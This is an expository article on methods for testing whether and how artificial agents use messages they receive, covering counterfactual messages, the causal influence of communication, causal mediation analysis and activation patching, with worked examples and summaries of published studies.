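# Tracing how agents process messages: counterfactual messages, causal mediation and activation patching

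## Messages, receivers and interventions

Artificial agents that work together often send each other messages. A message may be a symbol from a code that the agents developed during training, a paragraph of English, or a list of numbers that one neural network passes directly to another. Researchers study how a message affects the agent that receives it. That agent may ignore the message, react only to its arrival, or use its content. Because the agent can do its task well in all three cases, researchers can't distinguish them by task success alone. They therefore change the message and check whether the agent acts differently. If it does, they change parts of the agent's network to find the path through which the message affected the action.

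The idea of a sender and a receiver predates this research. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, start from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, one if by land and two if by sea. One person, the *sender*, can see the road and the water and hangs the lanterns. Another, the *receiver*, sees the lanterns and acts. In Lewis's game the receiver knows only the signal, but computer versions usually give it more information. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a round in which the sender and receiver each get their own observation, the sender produces a message, and the receiver uses the message and its own observation to choose an action.

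### Two doors

Take a hallway with two doors, one safe and one dangerous. The sender can see which is which, and it sends one word, "left" or "right", to a receiver that must open a door. The receiver also has a partial view of its own: it hears a noise from behind the dangerous door and places it on the correct side 85% of the time. (The noise and the 85% come from the decentralized tiger problem, a much-used test case for planning in teams, which *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes. There both agents stand listening in the hallway and neither knows the answer.)

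The receiver's partial view makes it hard to tell from outside whether the message affected its choice. A receiver that ignores the sender and relies on its own hearing still opens the safe door 85% of the time, so an observer who sees the sender say "left" and the receiver go left learns very little.

The receiver's *policy* assigns a probability to each action, given the noise and the message. If the noise favours the right-hand door and the message is "left", the policy might give 79% to left and 21% to right. Comparing these probabilities is more reliable than comparing single choices, because a receiver that draws its action at random from the policy can act differently on two identical runs.

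### How the message gets from input to action

In these systems the policy is a neural network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's *activation* on that input. The layers between input and output are called *hidden layers*. Because the weights stay fixed after training, a message can affect a trained receiver only by changing its activations.

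The receiver often has to act some time after the message arrives. A recurrent network handles this with a state, a list of activations that it updates at every step from the previous state and the new input. Suppose the receiver gets the message first, then listens at the doors for two more steps. By the time it chooses, the message is no longer among its inputs, so it can influence the choice only through the state. If one unit of that state keeps eight-tenths of its value per step, a message that entered as +1 leaves a value of 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two, plus or minus whatever the noises have added. If the state loses the message altogether, later parts of the network cannot recover it.

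Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, work differently. They split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the *residual stream*. A layer does not overwrite the stream. It computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at layer $\ell$

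$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell,$$

where $h$ is the stream and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. One part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. The other part, *attention*, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors it has computed from those positions, and adds the outcome to the stream at the current position.

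In the two-door case, the word "left" appears somewhere in the receiver's text, and the receiver produces its choice at the last position. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information from "left" to the last position, either directly or through tokens in between. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separate from what it takes. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on "left" and copy only the information that a message is there.

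Some agents exchange continuous vectors instead of words. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that such a vector is in effect another layer of activations, joining two networks into one larger network. Changing the message is then nearly the same operation as changing an activation at a different layer.

### Four questions about one message

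"Does the receiver use the message?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the message encode anything, for instance which door is safe?
2. Does its arrival change what the receiver does?
3. Does its content change what the receiver does?
4. Which components of the receiver (units, attention heads, whole layers) carry that content to the action?

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished *positive signaling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where the receiver's behaviour changes with the message. They trained small agents on simple games with a message channel and found positive signaling without positive listening. The messages carried information about what the sender was about to do, but the other agent ignored them.

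Positive listening still covers both responses to a message's arrival and responses to its content. Lowe and colleagues define it by comparing behaviour under some message with behaviour under a string of zeros, so a receiver could pass the test by reacting to any message at all. For example, a receiver might stop listening at the doors as soon as a word arrives and open whichever door is nearer. The message would change the receiver's behaviour, but "left" and "right" would have the same effect. Lazaridou and Baroni mention a similar case, in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever they said during those turns. Language models call for further caution because a message also gives the receiver more material to compute with, which may help or hurt regardless of the message's content.

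Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, test arrival and content separately. To test arrival, they compare the receiver's predictions with and without the sender's message. To test content, they replace the message with one that the same sender produced for a different problem. This *counterfactual message* is of the ordinary kind but has the wrong content.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a receiver's accuracy with no message, the right message and the wrong message. On a synthetic task, the receiver answered 8.6% of questions correctly without a message and 72.9% with the sender's message for that question. With a message meant for a question with a different answer, accuracy was 9.3%, so merely receiving a message barely helped. A second test suggests that the receiver was using the message's content and was not just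 confused by a mismatched message. When the experimenters swapped the fact held by the sender, the receiver picked the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9% of cases. On a set of natural questions, by contrast, the wrong message was much worse than none. Accuracy was 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with the wrong one.

None of this addresses the fourth question. Zhang and Emu say explicitly that their result evaluates the channel and does not map components.

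### Why correlation and decodability answer only the first question

A message encodes the safe door if the two vary together, so correlation is the right kind of evidence for encoding. But as evidence of whether the receiver uses the message, correlation can give both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the sender always names the safe door, and the receiver ignores the message and relies on its own hearing, which leads it to the safe door 85% of the time. Message and action then agree in 85% of rounds. Neither affects the other, but they share a common cause, the position of the danger. If an experimenter instead picks the message by tossing a coin, agreement drops to 50%.

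It is just as easy to make the opposite error and find no correlation when the message does affect the action. Suppose a lamp lights in half the rounds to signal that the receiver's job is to bolt the dangerous door instead of opening the safe one. If the receiver trusts the sender entirely, it goes to the door named in the message half the time and to the other door half the time. Over many rounds the correlation between message and action is zero, even though every choice depends on the message. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with this structure, in which the payoffs change at random from round to round, so that the best reply to a truthful message is one action as often as the other. Sorting the rounds by whether the lamp was lit would correct this error, but correcting the first error in the same way requires the observer to know and measure every common cause.

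*Probes* provide a more sophisticated kind of correlation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the property is *decodable* from those activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this shows only that the information is present. Later layers may never use it. For example, a receiver that ignores the sender still takes in the word "left" as input, and a probe may well find traces of it several layers up. Probes are also imperfect tests of whether information is present, because a weak probe can miss it and a very flexible one can find patterns in noise.

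Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the information probes can decode from a model's activations can differ in both directions from the information the model uses. They studied an image model that counts squares and rectangles. They ran it on a picture with two objects and on the same picture with one object removed, then copied activations from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the object that both pictures shared changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could decode the count there only weakly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect. The study used one small model and artificial pictures, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

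Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They split its activations into many features and picked out those that mattered most to a truth probe. The model's own answer was also sensitive to some of these. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to select the features, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for those that ranked high only for the probe. So features that matter mainly to a probe are poor but not worthless guides to what the model uses.

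### Two interventions

The coin toss worked because it cut the link between the message and the safe door. In the theory of causation, this is an *intervention*, which sets one variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rules governing everything else unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. When the knob is on high, the gas flows at full strength and the meat comes out well done. If somebody forces the flame to low by other means, with the knob still on high, the gas still flows at full strength because it is upstream of the flame, but the meat comes out rare.

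To hold "everything else fixed" in the two-door case, the experimenter changes the word and keeps the same noise, safe door and weights, but lets the hidden layers and the action vary, because the experiment measures how they respond. The word must also be the only route from sender to receiver. If the receiver can see the sender, who habitually stands in front of the safe door, changing the word alters only part of what passes between them. Zhang and Emu likewise require, for language models, that the message be the only path between the agents that changes.

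Changing the message can settle the questions about arrival and content. It cannot settle the one about components, and a receiver with three hidden units is enough to show why. Write +1 for left and −1 for right. The first unit copies the message, the second copies what the noise suggests, and the third copies the message again but has no connection to the output. Measure the choice by a *decision score*, the log probability of going left minus the log probability of going right, and let it be

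$$D = 3u_1 + 1.7u_2 + 0u_3.$$

A weight of 1.7 is correct for a noise that is 85% reliable. With the message "left" and a noise that favours the right-hand door, $D = 3 - 1.7 = 1.3$, which gives the same 79% chance of going left as before. With the message "right" and the same noise, $D = -4.7$ and the chance of going left is about 1%.

| Unit | Activation with "left" | Activation with "right" | $D$ with "left" if this unit alone changes sign |
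|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, message | +1 | −1 | −4.7 |
| $u_2$, noise | −1 | −1 | 4.7 |
| $u_3$, message, unconnected | +1 | −1 | 1.3 |

Changing the message changes the activations of $u_1$ and $u_3$. A probe would identify the same two units, because it could decode the message perfectly from either. Changing the units directly shows that only $u_1$ and $u_2$ affect the score, but $u_2$ has nothing to do with the sender. Only $u_1$ both responds to the message and affects the choice.

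Finding the components that carry a message's content requires one intervention on the message and another inside the receiver. The usual way to combine them is activation patching, in which researchers run the receiver once with the original message and once with an altered one, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the receiver's choice changes.

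## Changing the message to see whether the receiver uses it, 2018 to 2019

Research on agents that develop their own language grew quickly between 2016 and 2018, according to *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting their policies to earn more reward. The messages have no preset meaning, so researchers need a way to tell whether the agents are communicating at all. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the methods in use and found that most papers showed either that agents did better with a message channel or that certain messages correlated with certain observations or actions.

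Reward is good evidence in a *referential game*, where one agent describes an object and another has to pick it out of several. The agents can only send and interpret messages, so a better score almost has to come from better communication. It is weaker evidence when the agents also move around and act on their surroundings. Lowe and colleagues accept that if agents trained with a channel earn more than agents trained without one, the channel is doing something. But when two learning methods both include a channel, the one that earns more may simply have taught its agents to act better. Equal reward doesn't rule out communication either, since agents can sometimes coordinate equally well by convention. (Silencing trained agents by setting their messages to zero is no shortcut, because the unfamiliar input may itself disrupt the network.)

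For correlation, a common measure was *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

Researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The result is zero if the message doesn't help an observer predict the action, and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if there are two actions. A high value looks like evidence of communication because it is hard to see why an agent would learn to announce its actions if no other agent used the messages.

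### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents do learn this. They used matrix games, in which a table lists what each of two agents earns for every pair of actions. One agent, picked at random, sent a symbol. The other saw it and sent one back, and then both acted simultaneously, so each agent was both a sender and a receiver. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent and four, six or ten symbols. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and their interests only partly overlapped.

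The agents didn't learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. They settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions. When the experimenters drew new payoffs at random each round, the messages started to predict the senders' actions. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games reached 0.202, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols.

The experimenters then trained new agents with scrambled messages, and speaker consistency hardly changed. Each agent still produced a message, but the other agent received a random symbol instead, so the message could not affect anything.

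| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. In the default agent, the same hidden layers feed one output that chooses the action and another that chooses the message. To act well, the network has to learn hidden activations that differ between actions. The message output receives these activations too, so even with random, untrained weights it tends to produce different symbols before different actions. With separate networks the correlation mostly disappears, though 0.124 remains in the 4×4 games. The pattern was the same when the agents could remember the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm: 0.169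 by default, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

Reward would not have been a misleading measure here, since agents in the 2×2 games earned 1.43 on average by default and 1.42 with scrambled messages. The agents also had little to gain from using the messages. A classifier trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well without the message as with it, apparently because most of what the message could add could already be inferred from the payoffs.

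### The causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). The one-step version measures how much the message affects the receiver's next action. For each test game:

1. Fix the payoffs and everything else the receiver observes.
2. Take from the sender's policy the probability $p(m)$ of every possible message.
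3. Give the receiver each message in turn, and record the probabilities $p(a\mid m)$ that its policy assigns to its actions.
4. Multiply to get $p(a,m) = p(a\mid m)\,p(m)$, and add up over messages to get $p(a)$.
5. Put these into the mutual-information formula above, where $a$ is now the receiver's action.

The CIC is the average of the results over all test games. Step 3 is the intervention, in which the receiver gets messages that the sender may not have chosen in that game.

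Go back to the hallway with two doors and hold the noise fixed. Suppose the sender is equally likely to send "right" and "left", and the receiver opens the right-hand door with probability 0.9 after "right" and 0.1 after "left". The joint probabilities are 0.45 for each of the two combinations in which the receiver follows the message and 0.05 for each of the two in which it doesn't. Overall, the receiver opens each door half the time. So

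$$CIC = 2\left(0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

The lamp from the earlier example reverses the receiver's job in half the rounds. When it is lit, the receiver goes to the right-hand door with probability 0.1 after "right" and 0.9 after "left". The message's influence is still 0.368 in both lit and unlit rounds, so the CIC is 0.368. But if an observer pools the rounds first, all four combinations of message and door have probability 0.25, so the mutual information is zero.

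*Instantaneous coordination*, an earlier measure, has this weakness. It applies the same formula to the sender's message and the receiver's next action, but takes the probabilities from counts pooled over games. Lowe and colleagues criticise it for missing influence that depends on context, but still list a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening. It is not sufficient, because the receiver that ignores a truthful sender and relies on its own hearing would score about 0.27 nats on instantaneous coordination, even though its CIC is zero.

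### A floor that should be zero

Applied to the matrix games, the CIC confirmed that the agents were barely listening, but the numbers that Lowe and colleagues report are odd.

| Games | Symbols | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

They describe the minimum value as the one that results when changing the message has no effect on the action. Mutual information should then be zero, but the three minimums are $\ln 4$, $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$, the logarithms of the number of symbols.

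The printed algorithm doesn't explain this. It computes $p(a)$ by summing $p(a,m)$ over messages in step 4, which gives a floor of zero. Lowe and colleagues give the same algorithm and the same floors in the conference proceedings, so the mismatch isn't limited to the preprint. It would arise if the code averaged $p(a,m)$ over the $M$ messages instead of summing it. Then $p(a)$ would be $M$ times too small, and every fraction inside the logarithm would be $M$ times too large. Since the joint probabilities sum to one, the total would rise by exactly $\ln M$. This is a guess about the code, but it fits all three floors.

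If it is right, subtracting $\ln M$ recovers the true values, which average about 0.022 nats in the 2×2 games, 0.005 in the 4×4 games and nothing measurable in the 8×8 games. The conclusion still holds, but the 2% margin is then 2% of an artificial offset, which comes to 0.028 nats in the 2×2 games. If two messages were equally likely, and a receiver took an action 40% of the time after one and 60% of the time after the other, the influence would be only 0.020 nats and would fall inside the margin. So in the 89.3% of games counted as having no influence, the influence was small but not necessarily zero.

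### Which other messages could the sender have sent?

Any measure of this kind compares the original message with alternatives, and somebody has to decide how much weight each alternative gets. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a close relative of the CIC at the same time as Lowe and colleagues, but used it to train senders. A sender earns extra reward when its message $m$ changes what the receiver is likely to do. The influence of that message is

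$$D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a\mid m,s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{m'} p(a\mid m',s)\,p(m'\mid s)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the receiver's situation, including its memory. The symbol $D_{KL}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are the same. On the left is the receiver's policy given the original message. On the right is its average policy over the messages the sender might have sent, each weighted by the probability that the sender would send it. Averaged over the sender's messages, this divergence equals the mutual information, so the CIC and the influence reward differ mainly in that the reward gives a separate value for each message.

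Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two games about gathering apples. In *Cleanup*, an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow, and in *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick them too fast. With the influence reward for messages, the agents learned faster and collected more as a group for most of training. The best setting in *Cleanup* rewarded the message output only for influence.

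Jaques and colleagues argue that rewarding influence should lead to useful messages rather than manipulation, because the receiver learns to act only from the game's rewards and so will come to ignore a sender whose messages don't help it. In line with this, agents that were more influenced tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. However, this is a correlation between training runs, and good settings could raise both influence and reward. They also note that the argument depends on repeated play, where a sender that misleads others loses its influence over them.

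They also found that influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those moments but disappeared when they averaged it over the whole game.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) point out in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* that weighting the alternative messages by how often the sender uses them can hide a message's influence when the sender is repetitive. Suppose the sender says "left" 99% of the time in a given situation, and the receiver responds to each word as before. The receiver's average policy is then almost the same as its policy after "left", so "left" seems to have almost no influence. Their measure, the *Message Effect*, is the same kind of divergence but weights every possible message equally. It also measures the effect on the receiver's reply as well as on its choice.

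| Measure | Weight given to alternatives | Sender says "left" 50% of the time | Sender says "left" 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | Sender's policy | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| Influence in Jaques and colleagues, message "left" | Sender's policy | 0.368 | 0.0003 |
| Influence in Jaques and colleagues, message "right" | Sender's policy | 0.368 | 1.69 |
| Message Effect, either message | Equal | 0.368 | 0.368 |

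The two columns differ only in the sender. The CIC and the influence reward therefore describe the pair of agents in actual play, while the Message Effect describes what the receiver would do with each message. Equal weights are better for testing whether a receiver uses messages, although they may include messages the receiver never saw in training. The sender's own policy is the natural choice of weights for measuring how much a message matters from one game to the next.

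Bouchacourt and Baroni tried their measure on a game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They exchange single symbols from a vocabulary of ten until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Agents without memory succeeded in 84.8% of games when the experimenters blocked their messages and 96.9% when they didn't. The Message Effect of the fruit agent on the tool agent was 0.13 with messages blocked and 5.0 with messages allowed, and that of the tool agent on the fruit agent rose from 0.05 to 3.9. Each agent noticeably affected the other at least once in 88% of games with messages allowed, compared with 1.4% with messages blocked.

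The contrast is convincing, but the values of 5.0 and 3.9 are too high to be exact. With ten equally weighted symbols, the response to the original message makes up a tenth of the average it is compared with, so the divergence can't exceed $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The excess probably comes from sampling, because Bouchacourt and Baroni drew ten alternatives at random for each message, and ten independent draws from ten symbols miss the original about 35% of the time. The average can then be very far from the original response, which inflates the divergence.

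Agents with memory succeeded in 88.5% of games even with messages blocked, partly because an agent could signal something about its tools by choosing to continue instead of stopping. The Message Effect holds that choice fixed and varies only the symbol. With messages allowed, agents with memory did slightly better than those without (97.4%). Their Message Effects were lower, though, at 3.0 and 1.8, so a larger effect doesn't mean a more successful pair.

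### Arrival, usefulness and time

All of these measures compare messages with one another, so they test whether the receiver uses a message's content, not whether it reacts to a message arriving. The receiver that opens the nearer door as soon as any word arrives has a CIC and a Message Effect of zero, although it counts as a positive listener. A message can also influence the receiver without being informative. If the sender picks its word by tossing a coin and the receiver obeys, the CIC is still 0.368, even though the word is unrelated to which door is safe.

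Influence can also change while agents learn. In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) trained a new agent to move through a grid of rooms and objects. At every step, an already trained guide sent it one of nine messages, which made it learn much faster. They computed the CIC repeatedly during training and found that it tended to fall as the new agent improved and came to rely less on the guide. Measuring the CIC only at the end would have missed most of the guide's contribution.

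The one-step measures can also miss a message's effect on an action if the effect comes several steps later or depends on other messages. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the CIC to all the messages a receiver has had so far. The extended measure is the uncertainty about the receiver's action without those messages minus the uncertainty with them. Trying every possible sequence of messages would take too long, so the method trains a second policy to predict the receiver's action probabilities without access to the messages, and compares it with the receiver's own policy. The method also uses the difference in training to encourage the receiver to listen.

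### The receiver as a closed box

These measures use only the receiver's inputs and its action probabilities. Researchers later applied them to latent messages made of continuous internal states. Lowe and colleagues also suggest checking the weights that connect the message to the receiver's first layer. If all of these weights are zero, the receiver can't be using the message. Nonzero weights prove very little, however. In Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, the weights on the message were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, though the message had almost no effect.

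The receiver with three hidden units, whose decision score was $D = 3u_1 + 1.7u_2 + 0u_3$, behaves the same as a second receiver with $D = 1.5u_1 + 1.7u_2 + 1.5u_3$. Since $u_1$ and $u_3$ both copy the message, the two receivers choose each door with the same probability for every message and every noise, so every measure in this section gives the same result for both. But they process the message differently internally. When the message is "left" and the noise favours the right-hand door, changing the sign of $u_1$ alone lowers the score from 1.3 to −4.7 in the first receiver and only to −1.7 in the second, where $u_3$ still carries half of the message's effect.

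## Following the effect through internal components, 2020 to 2022

Telling such receivers apart requires changing something inside them. The method, *causal mediation analysis*, came from medical statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the *mediator*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models, with the input text as the treatment and parts of the network as mediators. For an agent that receives a message, the message is the treatment, a component is the mediator and the decision score is the outcome.

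### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through aspirin. To measure the direct effect, researchers would give patients the drug but keep their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding other variables constant doesn't remove the direct effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug.

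Pearl calls these effects *natural* because each patient's aspirin level is one the patient would have chosen, not a dose the experimenter picked. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the same direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure".

For messages, let $m$ be the original message and $m^*$ the counterfactual message. Let $h(m)$ be the activation that a component takes when the receiver gets $m$, and let $D(m, z)$ be the decision score when the receiver gets $m$ but the experimenter sets the component to $z$. Everything else the receiver gets stays fixed. The total effect, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect are then

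$$TE = D(m, h(m)) - D(m^*, h(m^*)),$$

$$NDE = D(m, h(m^*)) - D(m^*, h(m^*)),$$

$$NIE = D(m^*, h(m)) - D(m^*, h(m^*)).$$

The total effect (TE) is the change in output when the message changes and the component responds. The direct effect is the change in output when the message changes but the component keeps its original value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change in output when the message stays the same but the component takes the value it would have under the new message. Recovery is $NIE/TE$. The direct effect bypasses only the chosen component and may still pass through many others.

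Vig and colleagues point out that an experimenter can run the same network on the same input under any intervention. This makes the effects easier to measure than in medicine, where one would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

### A linear receiver

Suppose a receiver's decision score is

$$D = 2h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.5m, \qquad h_1 = h_2 = m,$$

where $m$ is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and a positive score favours the left-hand door. The original message is "left" and the counterfactual message is "right". Changing $m$ from −1 to +1 moves the score from −3 to +3, so the total effect is 6.

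To find the indirect effect through $h_1$, we keep the message "right" and set $h_1$ to +1, its activation under "left". The score rises by 4 of the possible 6, to $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and the receiver now favours the left-hand door even though the message is still "right".

| Restored to its value with "left" | $D$ | Recovery | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 | 5% |
| $h_1$ | +1 | 4/6 | 73% |
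| $h_2$ | −2 | 1/6 | 12% |
| Direct path ($0.5m$) | −2 | 1/6 | 12% |
| All three | +3 | 1 | 95% |

The three shares sum to one because the receiver is linear and the three routes are parallel. Restoring $h_1$ adds 4 to the score whatever the other terms are. In a non-linear receiver, the effect of one component can depend on another, so the shares can sum to more or less than one.

### Pronouns and facts

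Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. In one example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% as the next word after "The nurse said that". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. Their outcome was the ratio of "he" to "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1. To find which neurons mediated this change, they left "nurse" in the text and set neurons at that word to the activations they had when the word was "man".

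They did this with sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons had the same effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) or the first layer.

A second experiment tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by one of two endings, one suited to the nurse and the other to the farmer. This time Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and copied the resulting attention weights. Changing ten of the model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them all.

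Both designs can be applied to messages by changing the message instead of a word, but copying attention weights can miss how the model passes on a message's content. If one message has "left" where the other has "right", an attention head may give that position the same weight in both cases but pass on different information. Copying the head's output would detect this difference.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the components that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, they saved its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the correct answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first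 run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs was that activation's indirect effect.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and token recovered up to 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect, with the largest recovery at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

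Meng and colleagues tested whether the restored states worked through the MLPs. They restored a state but froze the MLP outputs for that token at their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

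*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, although the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token. The evidence for such a narrow location is weaker, however. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the MLP test on GPT-2 XL but swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, which in Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise gave a peak 40% to 75% higher than the sum of the same layers' separate effects.

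The three runs can also be used to study messages. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compares a language model answering a question alone with the same model answering after three other models have argued for a wrong answer. The prompt without these messages is shorter, so most tokens in the longer prompt have no counterpart in it. The paper therefore compares the runs just before the answer letter, a position that both prompts share. A counterfactual message of the same length avoids this problem and lets researchers copy activations at the message itself.

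### Activation patching, step by step

For a receiver that gets a message, activation patching works as follows:

1. **Record the original run.** Give the receiver the original message, note the decision score $D_{\text{orig}}$, and save the activation of every component at every time step or token.
2. **Run the reference.** Give the receiver the counterfactual message with the same observation and memory, and note the score $D_{\text{ref}}$.
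3. **Copy one component.** Repeat the reference run, but overwrite one component's activation at one time step or token with the saved value. Let everything after it compute as usual, and note the score $D_{\text{patch}}$.
4. **Measure recovery:**

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patch}} - D_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{orig}} - D_{\text{ref}}}.$$

5. **Repeat** for other components, time steps or tokens, and then for other cases.

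A recovery of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means it restored the whole effect of the message. Values can fall outside this range because some components make the choice that the message favours less likely. The measure is useless if the message had almost no effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of messages, and many times more if the experimenter tests every token separately. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with large components, such as the residual stream at a whole layer, then moving to individual heads or neurons.

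Repeating the test at each time step can show when a component carries the message. In the recurrent receiver that gets the message before it listens at the doors, the message can affect the choice only through the state. Copying the whole state at any point after the message arrives must therefore give a recovery of exactly 1, which makes this a good check of the code. Copying a single unit of the state at each step shows how long that unit carries information that affects the choice.

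In a transformer, the corresponding pattern runs across layers and tokens. If the receiver reads the word "left" and makes its choice at the end of its prompt, copying the residual stream at "left" in early layers can recover the effect. Recovery at "left" falls in the layers after attention has moved the information to other tokens, and recovery at the last token rises when the information arrives there.

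### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above restores original activations in a reference run. Researchers can also do the opposite and insert reference activations into the original run to see how far the score falls. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first *denoising* and the second *noising*. In the linear receiver, both change the score by the same amount. Inserting $h_1 = -1$ into the original run lowers the score by 4, from 3 to −1, and restoring the original $h_1$ in the reference run raises it by 4.

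They can give opposite results in other receivers. Suppose two units both signal "left" in the original run and "right" in the reference run. One receiver's score is +3 if both units signal "left" and −3 otherwise, while another's is +3 if at least one of them signals "left" and −3 otherwise.

| Units needed for a score of +3 | Restore one unit in the reference run | Insert one reference value into the original run |
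|---|---|---|
| Both | Stays at −3 | Falls from +3 to −3 |
| Either | Rises from −3 to +3 | Stays at +3 |

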